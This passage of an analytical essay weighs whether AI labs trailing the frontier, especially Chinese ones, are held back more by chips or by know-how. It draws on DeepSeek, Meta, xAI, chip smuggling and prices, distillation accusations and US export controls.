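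Palazzolo also reported that developers found it easier to catch up with OpenAI in reasoning than in traditional language models. The time rivals took to match GPT-4 supports this. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's method too, and even a rival as capable as Anthropic took about a year to match the model, with Claude 3. But matching GPT-4 required a very large and expensive pretraining run, so chips may account for much of the longer delay.

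Many valuable secrets are harder for outsiders to infer. If a lab finds a better way to filter its training text, users see only a somewhat better model and cannot tell whether the improvement came from data, architecture or more chips. OpenAI's recent jump in pretraining may involve methods of this kind. Followers have no clear result to aim for in such cases, so R1 is weak evidence of how quickly they would rediscover these methods.

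According to CSIS, some of the techniques in DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 papers were new, while American companies had already found others but not disclosed them. So DeepSeek rediscovered at least some undisclosed methods. But this doesn't show how many more it missed, or how long the American companies had used the ones it found.

R1 also caught up with a model that OpenAI was about to replace. OpenAI had announced o3, which was considerably stronger, a month before R1's release. An experiment in the DeepSeek paper shows why further progress might need more hardware. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 47% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when the same base model was trained on R1's answers instead. The researchers concluded that this second method, distillation, is the economical choice for small models, but that advancing beyond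 existing models may take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. A lab with few chips can rely on distillation only while a stronger model is available to learn from.

### Meta's chips and Llama 4

Meta is a good test of the opposite situation. It could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford, had long employed well-known AI researchers and had built the most widely used open models. In October 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Meta was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, larger than any other he had heard of. He expected the company to have more than 1.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025, although it would use many of them to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram.

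Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, and they disappointed most people who tried them. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Maverick, the stronger of the two, below the version of DeepSeek's V3 released a few weeks before. Meta had advertised Maverick's high position on a popular leaderboard, but it had used a special version tuned for conversation to get it. The largest model, Behemoth, was still in training at the time, and Meta never released it.

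Meta's own figures suggest that chips were not the problem. Maverick took 2.38 million hours on H100s, slightly less chip time than DeepSeek spent on V3 using H800s, which have slower links between chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips supplies that many hours in a day. Maverick also learned from Behemoth, so the comparison leaves out some of the compute behind it. But Meta trained Behemoth on about 32,000 chips, a third of the cluster Zuckerberg had described. The training used roughly 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 16 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, and Meta still did not want to release the resulting model.

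SemiAnalysis published an explanation of what had gone wrong in July 2025. It blamed a design for handling long texts that left the model with blind spots, and a change partway through training in how the model assigned work to its specialised parts. It also blamed a switch to Meta's own web-crawled data, which the company had trouble cleaning, and the lack of a leader to choose between rival research groups. More chips would not have fixed these failures of know-how, data and organisation. But SemiAnalysis relied largely on unnamed sources, and people who have just watched a project fail may not agree on the reasons.

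### What changed after Meta hired its rivals' researchers

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. Over the summer it hired dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, often for very high pay. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4, became chief scientist of the new group, and another recruit, Trapit Bansal, had worked on o1.

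The group presented its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after it began rebuilding Meta's methods. Meta said the new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick's performance with less than a tenth of the compute. Artificial Analysis placed Muse Spark close behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, a far better position than Llama 4 had reached.

If Meta's figure is accurate, its methods became more than ten times as efficient in a year. Shared progress, at the usual estimate of threefold a year, would explain a factor of three. The remaining factor of three or more would come from catching up, and equals about a year of progress in methods. It is close to the fourfold shortfall Liang once guessed for Chinese labs. This suggests that Meta, despite having far more chips than DeepSeek, lacked about as much know-how as the Chinese labs, and closed much of the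 gap by hiring people who had that know-how.

However, Meta chose the comparison itself, and Maverick was a weak starting point. The company also bought expertise in data, replaced its leadership and acquired more chips in the same year, any of which could have produced part of the gain. The recruits' value may also have come from their general ability rather than their knowledge of former employers' methods. Still, Meta's recovery fits one of the signs of a binding constraint better than any other case here, because results improved soon after the company eased its suspected shortage of know-how.

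Meta has not caught up with the leaders since. On 18 November 2026, the top three models in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The know-how that new hires bring from another lab loses value as that lab makes further progress, so a single round of hiring may narrow a trailing lab's gap only temporarily.

### xAI's rise with large clusters

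Early results from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that chips were enough to catch up with the leading labs. Musk founded it in 2023 with eleven researchers and engineers, several of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2024, xAI installed 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, and doubled the number of chips by early 2025. It used this cluster, Colossus, for Grok 3, released in February 2025, and Grok 4, released that July. Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 first among the models it had tested.

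xAI had therefore reached the front, at least on benchmarks, a little over two years after it was founded. Its history supports Liang's theory that a lab with enough compute will attract talent and catch up, and it is hard to reconcile with the strongest claims that the frontier labs' secrets hold others back. But xAI's founders had brought know-how from other labs, and by 2025 anyone could read how DeepSeek had trained R1. xAI applied an approach whose main features were by then public, on a scale that few others could afford. It said it had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3.

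Grok 4's lead lasted four weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed at least as well. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put Grok 4's training compute at about 7.6 times GPT-5's, although an error of a few times in either estimate could shrink that gap considerably. Secret methods may explain only part of the gap, since xAI may have chosen to use more chips to save time.

### Why xAI fell back

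xAI went on to build an even larger site nearby, Colossus 2, for which Musk announced a first batch of 550,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 chips. In February 2026 the company became part of SpaceX. Yet on 10 November Musk said that Grok 4.8, which it had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as International Business Times UK reported. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. The admission is credible because it could only hurt the product. The forecast deserves less trust, since Musk had originally expected Grok 5 by the end of 2025.

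Organisation probably explains part of the decline. By February 2026 half of xAI's twelve founders had left. In March Musk wrote that the company had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. The founders who left took know-how with them, so an outsider can't easily tell whether xAI suffered from poor management or from a shortage of people who knew how to train a frontier model. A lab that loses such people may keep its chips and written records but become worse at using them.

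Data could also matter. Anthropic and OpenAI have many programmers as customers, whose use reveals where models fail at long coding tasks. Both companies have also spent years collecting expert annotation, which Liang considered DeepSeek's main weakness in post-training. xAI has posts from Musk's social network X, but these are probably less useful for teaching a model to write software. SpaceX later bought Cursor, a popular coding tool. The purchase is consistent with a lack of coding data, though it also brought SpaceX customers and engineers.

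xAI's advantage in chips has also shrunk. Colossus was exceptional in 2024, but Anthropic and OpenAI have greatly increased their compute since then. Nobody has published comparable figures for the chips that each company devotes to research, so part of xAI's decline may come from the leaders' growth in hardware.

A company can have both chips and know-how and still trail, as Google did. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's researchers had already invented the transformer, and the company had been making its own AI chips for years. Google's first competing chatbot, Bard, was clearly weaker. Google then merged its two main AI groups in April 2023 and had some of the world's best models by 2025. Slow decisions and divided teams seem the most likely reasons for the delay, and neither would show up in a description of a lab that covered only its chips and methods.

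### DeepSeek's attempts to train on Huawei chips

DeepSeek's troubles after R1 show how hardware can hold back a lab with good methods. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training runs kept failing, even after Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's offices. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the finished model. The newspaper's sources said these failures were the main reason the model missed its planned May launch, but that labelling the data had also taken longer than expected.

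DeepSeek had shown months earlier that it knew how to build a competitive reasoning model on Nvidia hardware. But it lacked the know-how to train on another company's chips, which it needed only because export controls restricted its access to Nvidia's.

The company later made some progress. When DeepSeek previewed its V4 models in April 2026, Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model, according to a Reuters report carried by The Daily Star, *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips for V4. Fortune (2026) refers more broadly to DeepSeek's ability to train and run its model on Huawei's chips, but Huawei confirmed only that its chips were used for part of the smaller model's training. The South China Morning Post noted at the time that leading Chinese models still depended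 on advanced American chips for training.

At the meeting in May, investors asked more questions about training on domestic chips than about any other subject, according to ChinaTalk. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it had sold to larger Chinese internet companies. Liang gave few details about training on these chips. He said DeepSeek's researchers can spend half their time on projects they choose, as long as compute is available.

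### Customers DeepSeek could not serve

A shortage of chips is easier to see in DeepSeek's service than in its research. In February 2025, soon after R1 made it famous, the company stopped selling credit to developers for almost three weeks because its servers were overloaded. Figures it published that month put R1's income at $562,027 on an average day, with a profit margin of 545%, ChinaTalk reports. The figures assumed every user paid R1's full price, which many did not. Even so, a company turning away business this profitable would pay well above the usual price for more chips, or would be unable to get them quickly at any price.

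The same shortage affected V4 more than a year later. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash and attributed the difference to "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to The Daily Star. It expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems became available. It also warned that V4 would have problems with throughput, the amount of text it can process at once, until the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reports. V4-Pro uses about 49 billion parameters for each token and V4-Flash about 13 billion, so V4-Pro should cost roughly four times as much to run. The remaining factor of about three could reflect the shortage, or simply a decision to charge more for a better product.

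These limits are good evidence that chips held back DeepSeek's business, but weaker evidence that they held back its research. A lab could train excellent models and still have too few chips to serve a sudden surge of users. Frontier labs also ration their products. In March 2025 OpenAI limited how many images each user could generate, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, joked that the demand was melting the company's chips.

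DeepSeek's lag behind the leaders bears more directly on research. R1 came out four months after OpenAI first showed o1, whereas V4-Pro trailed American models by about eight months in CAISI's tests. DeepSeek's researchers presumably knew at least as much by then, so the rising cost of frontier training is a natural explanation for the longer lag. But the lag may have grown less than these figures suggest, because R1's four months refer to one new ability, measured mainly on tests that DeepSeek chose, while CAISI's figure covers many abilities.

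Scarcity may also have made DeepSeek's methods better. The H800 could calculate almost as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. As CSIS explains, many of DeepSeek's improvements were well suited to that limitation, which also supports the company's claim to have trained V3 on H800s. Fortune reports that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told an interviewer that researchers with limited compute come up with "extremely smart algorithms". He wants permission to sell more chips to China, so he benefits if Americans think the controls make Chinese labs stronger. DeepSeek still faced delays later, despite the efficiency it had gained.

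### How much a few cases can prove

R1 refutes the claim that a competent follower always needs years to rebuild a withheld method, and Llama 4 refutes the claim that a company with a frontier lab's chips will automatically match that lab's models. DeepSeek's failed training runs show that proven methods are not enough when the available chips work poorly for training. Hardly anyone defends these claims this strictly, but looser versions are common in arguments over export controls and secrecy.

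The cases cannot show how often a shortage of chips or of know-how matters most, because they include only methods that outsiders know about. Outsiders know about o1's method because OpenAI sold a product that depended on it. They could not include a method that stayed inside a lab and that no follower ever found. Followers may fail to discover nine such methods for every one they rebuild as quickly as o1's.

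The examples of companies with many chips have a similar problem. Anthropic had few chips when it was founded in 2021, but later got a great many and joined the leaders, so nobody now counts it as a follower. A search for followers with plenty of chips finds only the labs for which chips were not enough, which makes hardware look less useful than it is. The two most expensive examples, Meta and xAI, also have unusually powerful owners who make many decisions themselves, so their problems may not be typical.

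Comparing one company before and after a change avoids some of these difficulties. Comparing Meta in 2025 with Meta in 2026 is more informative than comparing Meta with DeepSeek, because Meta's main business, owner and access to chips stayed much the same. But Meta replaced its researchers, data, leadership and training software at almost the same time, and only the company could say which of these changes made Muse Spark better than Llama 4.

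## What followers pay for: chips, people and rivals' outputs

A lab's purchases are a useful check on what its leader says, because a lab that misjudges its needs loses money. If a shortage is holding followers back, they should be willing to pay well above the normal price for what is scarce, or to take risks to get it. Chinese labs do both for restricted chips. They also recruit researchers from American labs and, according to those labs, train on the outputs of American models on a large scale.

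### The premium on restricted chips

American rules bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, but traders there offer them anyway. Reuters' *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* gives prices for a server with eight B300 chips in late 2025 and April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* cites a Financial Times figure for June. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports offers from late November.

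| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Chinese price relative to American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about $570,000 | about $500,000 | 1.1 times |
| April 2026 | about $1 million | about $550,000 | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | over $1.1 million | $550,000, if unchanged since April | 2 times |
| November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | $570,000 to $680,000, as the markup implies | 5 to 6 times |

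In late 2025, after three years of export controls, a Chinese buyer paid only about 14% more than an American for an Nvidia server. This is some evidence against the view that chips were Chinese labs' worst shortage at the time. But grey-market servers come without Nvidia's support and carry a risk of American sanctions, so buyers would normally expect a discount. A lab also might not have been able to buy thousands of servers at once at that price.

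The premium grew when supply shrank. Reuters' sources blamed a crackdown on smuggling, particularly the March 2026 prosecution of a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker. Chinese firms could not easily do without the chips, or demand would have fallen as the price rose and kept the premium small. Some buyers turned to much worse hardware. Servers built around the five-year-old A100 roughly tripled in price between late 2025 and June, to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000), and companies modified gaming cards to run AI.

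A lab that had to buy all its chips at November's price, 5.5 times the American one, would get less than a fifth of the compute for its money. If effective compute at the frontier grows 9.9-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation of lags, that handicap equals about nine months of progress, and April's premium equals about three. Aschenbrenner's 2024 guess that the controls tripled the cost of compute falls between the two. These figures overstate the handicap, because labs also own chips they bought earlier for less, and November's price is the top of the range sellers were asking.

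Beijing causes part of the premium. Washington loosened its restrictions on the H200, a less powerful Nvidia chip, in 2026, but Chinese customs held up chips that had legal approval. The first small shipments went through only around September, according to *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026).

High prices also do not show that labs want the chips for research. Reuters attributes much of the demand to technology companies that need hardware to serve users. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that usage in February and March 2026 was as much as six or seven times December's. However, a lab that uses a chip for research gives up the income it could earn by serving customers with it. Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, and serves it on the weaker H20, according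 to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. It soon ran out of capacity and put subscribers on a waiting list. If that account is right, Moonshot valued its best chips highly enough for research to keep them for that purpose while turning away income.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The annual volume of smuggled chips roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025.

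Epoch AI combined two separate estimates of the number of diverted chips. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that traders diverted about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine tenths of that total. In the larger, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres, according to Bloomberg, seem to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Epoch AI then assumed that about a quarter of all diversion is discovered, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The other estimate multiplies the number of traders in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. The medians of the two estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close.

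Earlier estimates by a ChinaTalk analyst and by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, are similar in size. They provide little independent support, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its market estimate.

Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is reasonable from Nvidia's point of view, since the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China are only about 3% of the world's AI compute. They matter far more to China, which had acquired only about 1.2 million through legal imports or domestic production, so smuggling raised its compute by about 55%. At 9.9-fold annual growth, that increase is worth a little over two months of progress, which closes only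 a small part of the gap.

Several reports link restricted chips to particular labs. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek used thousands of smuggled chips, a claim Nvidia said "seems far-fetched". In February 2026, a senior American official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). In November, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of Blackwell hardware in six Chinese models. These traces don't prove smuggling, because a lab can also use Blackwell chips in another country.

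### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres and used them remotely. Until November 2026, American rules mostly governed where chips went rather than who used them. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that a White House adviser said Moonshot had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. According to the Financial Times, as cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in the region. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out these chips, so Chinese labs had more compute than the domestic total suggests.

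The market's reaction to new limits on remote use gives some idea of how important this demand was. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s within days of the rule taking effect on 19 November. Two people in the trade said the chips had been destined for data centres that rent to Chinese firms. Asian data centres sought American customers for their spare capacity, and rental prices dipped. In the same week, traders in China were asking five or six times the American price for B300 servers. A glut outside China and a shortage inside it are what we would expect if Chinese customers had been renting a large share of those chips. But the account relies on a few traders, and nobody has published how many chips each lab rented.

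### Why DeepSeek buys from Huawei

DeepSeek's purchases of Huawei chips are weaker evidence of its immediate needs. On paper, its allocation of 16,000 Ascend 950s is a substantial addition. Each chip can do about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so together they equal about 8,000 H100s, compared with the 20,000 or so that DeepSeek already had in May 2026.

Yet Liang told investors that bigger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could get some non-compliant chips. He said DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry, ChinaTalk reports. His comparison with bigger companies is plausible, since Reuters' sources said in April that many large companies avoided owning Nvidia hardware directly for fear of sanctions. That caution may be fading, as ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese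 technology news, includes a June report that big Chinese firms were increasingly buying Nvidia B300s without middlemen.

Liang may also have wanted to please Beijing, which reportedly plans to spend 2 trillion yuan on AI computing and to require that 80% of the equipment come from Chinese suppliers. But the purchases also make sense as insurance against being unable to buy Nvidia's chips. If the lab could count on buying those, it would have less reason to have its engineers work on hardware that had already delayed one of its models.

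### What researchers bring with them

Chinese companies have recruited a few prominent people from frontier labs. Wu Yonghui, a vice-president at Google DeepMind who had spent 17 years at Google, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research. Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent. In September 2025, Chinese media reported that Tencent had offered him up to 100 million yuan (about $14 million). Tencent dismissed the story as a rumour. In December it announced that he was its chief AI scientist but did not disclose his pay.

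Such people know things that no paper contains. In a 1974 study of British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser, the sociologist Harry Collins found that no team succeeded from written instructions alone, and that every successful team had personal contact with people who had already built one. Some of what the teams learned this way was hard to put into words, and some had seemed too obvious or unimportant to write down.

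In AI, much of this knowledge concerns failures. For example, DeepSeek's first trials of reinforcement learning failed because the models were too small. Until DeepSeek published this, a researcher who had seen the same failure at another lab could have saved a new employer months by suggesting a larger model. Experienced researchers may also recognise from a training curve that a run is about to fail, or know which gains in small experiments usually disappear in large ones. But recruits cannot bring their old lab's chips, data or software, and they may need colleagues with similar experience to use what they know.

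Hiring from frontier labs does not seem essential to matching their older results. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University found that more than half of the people named on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. DeepSeek still rebuilt o1's method within months.

American companies appear to pay much more for the same kind of person. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were. The difference may mean know-how was scarcer at Meta than at Tencent, but Meta also had more money to spend, and Chinese researchers may accept less pay to live at home. Meta kept looking for know-how outside the company and tried to buy Manus, a developer of AI agents, but the Chinese government blocked the purchase in April 2026, according to ETO.

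### Claims of large-scale distillation

American labs made their most detailed accusations about distillation in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to improve their own models. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had conducted nearly 29 million more exchanges between April and June. The table compares these numbers with the roughly 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used in the later training of R1.

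| Accused lab | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Relative to R1's 800,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.2 times |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 4 times |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 16 times |
| Alibaba | nearly 29 million | 36 times |

The comparison is rough, because one long task can take dozens of exchanges and a lab may throw many answers away. It still suggests that three of the four labs could have collected enough material for a substantial stage of training, though DeepSeek's total is small by this standard.

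OpenAI followed on 30 September by accusing Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

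DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not replied to the state-owned Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) appeared. The Chinese government did respond after American agencies accused six companies in September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that its commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, but also defended distillation itself as a common, neutral technique that American companies use too.

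Outside experts disagree more about how much distillation helps than about whether it occurs. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the claims, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". It credits Moonshot with scaling up known methods, data and training environments, and notes that Kimi K3 ranked second on one independent index and third on another. These rankings are weak evidence that distillation contributed little, however, because a model trained on the best models' answers could also rank high.

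In MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, said concerns about distillation were largely overblown because it is only a small part of training. But a small part of training can matter a great deal, as R1's brief reinforcement learning stage did.

But The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* counts Kimi K3's weak test results in mathematics and hacking as possible signs of distillation. Moonshot says the model's new architecture gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute. If the company is right, it has valuable know-how of its own, even if it also learned from others.

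Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic supports export controls and argues that distillation makes them look less effective than they are. Prime Intellect and many other defenders of Chinese labs benefit from open models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the public disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. To measure that contribution, a lab would have to train the same model with and without the rival's outputs and compare the results.

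### What a rival's outputs replace

Distillation can reduce the number of chips a lab needs. Suppose a follower wants correct solutions to hard problems, and its own model solves such a problem about once in 1,000 attempts. A frontier model that succeeds half the time needs only about two attempts, and those run on the other company's chips.

The same outputs can replace data the lab would otherwise have to buy. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria so that its grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. This would have been a cheap substitute for the expert annotation that Liang said DeepSeek could not afford. A former ByteDance researcher cited in Anthropic's *2028* described distillation as a shortcut that lets labs avoid investing in their own data pipelines.

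Outputs can also replace know-how. A lab that doesn't know how to train a model to recover from mistakes during a long programming task can train on examples of Claude doing so. Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on programming, the use of software tools and other tasks with many steps. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. A follower that reacts this fast can start learning from a frontier lab's progress almost as soon as a model is released, even if the lab publishes nothing about its methods.

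Anthropic argues that distillation still requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it too. Training on a rival's answers takes few chips. If each of the 29 million answers attributed to Alibaba's campaign contained 2,000 tokens, training a model with 49 billion active parameters on all of them once would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. That is about 12,000 hours on one H100, or $24,000 at $2 an hour. A lab needs far more chips to build a base model good enough to benefit from the answers, and to run reinforcement learning afterwards. Anthropic's argument therefore holds for a lab that wants a strong model of its own, but tighter chip supplies would do little to stop a lab that already has a good base model from copying.

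### How far purchases reveal the greater need

Labs spend much more on chips than on people or rivals' outputs. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 29 million answers of 2,000 tokens from a rival's model would cost about $1.5 million, less than the price of two B300 servers in China in April. Total spending is a poor guide to which input is scarcer, because frontier labs also spend most of their money on compute, and a follower that pays little for outputs may still gain a great deal from them. The premium over the normal price of chips is better evidence, and it strongly supports the view that Chinese labs are short of them.

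A high price for chips also raises the value of know-how, because a better method gets more out of every chip. A B300 server does roughly as much 8-bit arithmetic as 20 H100s, so the chips DeepSeek had in May equalled about 1,000 of these servers. At April's Chinese price, those would be worth about $1 billion. A method that doubled the efficiency of all DeepSeek's work would have saved it that much by doing the work of another 1,000 servers. Even a compute multiplier of 1.2, meaning 20% more from the same chips, would have been worth about $200 million, and Amodei says frontier companies find multipliers of that size regularly.

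That is about 14 times the pay that Chinese media reported for Yao Shunyu. If recruits from frontier labs reliably brought even one such method, Chinese companies should be bidding far more for them. Perhaps the methods go out of date too quickly, or work only with the old lab's data and software. Employers may also struggle to tell what a recruit knows before hiring them, in which case pay would understate the value of know-how.

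Labs with better access to chips also seek know-how and copy outputs. Meta, which had plenty of chips, spent heavily on researchers and on a stake in a data company. The American lab Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to refine its Inkling model, and Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 itself, MarketWatch reports. The chip controls on China applied to neither company, though both had less money for chips than the frontier labs. Copying can therefore save time and money even where labs can legally buy chips. If Chinese labs got many more chips and kept copying as much as before, that would suggest they also lack data or know-how.

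## Restricting publication compared with restricting hardware

Governments and frontier labs can slow followers by making chips harder to get or by keeping know-how from spreading. The United States has restricted chips since 2022. Labs have imposed most of the limits on know-how, although the US and Chinese governments have also drafted rules.

### Four years of American chip controls

The first chip controls came in October 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes their aim as strangling China's AI and supercomputing industries by cutting off high-end chips. But the controls left a large gap because, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials put too much weight on how fast chips exchange data and underestimated what a lab could do with many weaker ones. Nvidia could therefore sell China the H800, on which DeepSeek later trained V3. RAND says the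 Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but took a year to correct it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, made the correction in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect in November 2023. Nvidia could no longer sell the H800 in China and offered the H20 instead, which has about 15% of the H100's computing performance. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes how, in December 2024, the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and added 140 companies to its trade blacklist. Reports of the memory ban had appeared in July, so Chinese firms had five months to stockpile.

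The US then both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also blocked sales of the H20 that spring, then allowed them again in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule extending the blacklist to affiliates of listed companies (Federal Register, 2025).

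A larger loosening followed in January 2026. Until then, officials had by default refused licences to sell China the H200, a considerably better chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed them to review applications case by case. Shipments of each chip model to China cannot exceed half of shipments to American customers, and exports must not delay American orders. Few H200s had reached China by the autumn, because Chinese customs held them up.

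The latest rule concerns rented chips, on which Chinese labs rely heavily for frontier training. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary already needed a licence to obtain advanced chips, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains, but it could use another company's chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 to keep serving them. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because officials think smugglers are more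 likely to divert chips from those countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That equals about 760 H100s at one site or across linked sites. With the chips running at 40% of their rated speed, a lab renting all 760 could repeat DeepSeek's experiments on multi-head latent attention in six days and the training of V3 in about four months. A run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 would take about seven years. The rule therefore restricts frontier training far more than the search for new methods. Barnett thought export controls would hardly slow that search anyway.

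### What the controls have done to Chinese labs

The effects of hardware restrictions are clearest in the prices Chinese labs pay for chips and the limits they place on customers. Premiums on smuggled servers are rising. Zhipu cut new sign-ups for its coding service to 20% of the earlier daily number after demand overwhelmed its servers, which an Asia Society commentary cites as a sign of a critical shortage.

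An effect on the models themselves is harder to find. Chinese models trailed by about seven months on average between 2023 and 2025, and estimates for 2026 range from four to nine months. The lag has not clearly grown, even though the rules became much stricter after the first year. Chips may matter less than regulators assumed, or Chinese labs may have made up for the lost supply with older stock, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation. DeepSeek's best-known models are weak evidence about strict controls, because the company trained them on chips that the first rule did not cover.

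In the report on the Shanghai conference, Graylin judges that the controls measurably hinder Chinese labs, which have no clean way around them at the frontier. But he thinks each further tightening has less effect because the labs have adapted. The rule on rented chips will test that view. If Chinese frontier models fall further behind in 2027 while distillation continues as before, rented chips probably mattered a great deal.

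### Four ways to keep know-how back

The simplest way for a lab to restrict know-how is to stop publishing its methods, which requires no law and no new staff. Its rivals then have to rediscover the methods. DeepSeek took four months to do this for o1, but rediscovery could take much longer for a method whose effects nobody outside the lab can see.

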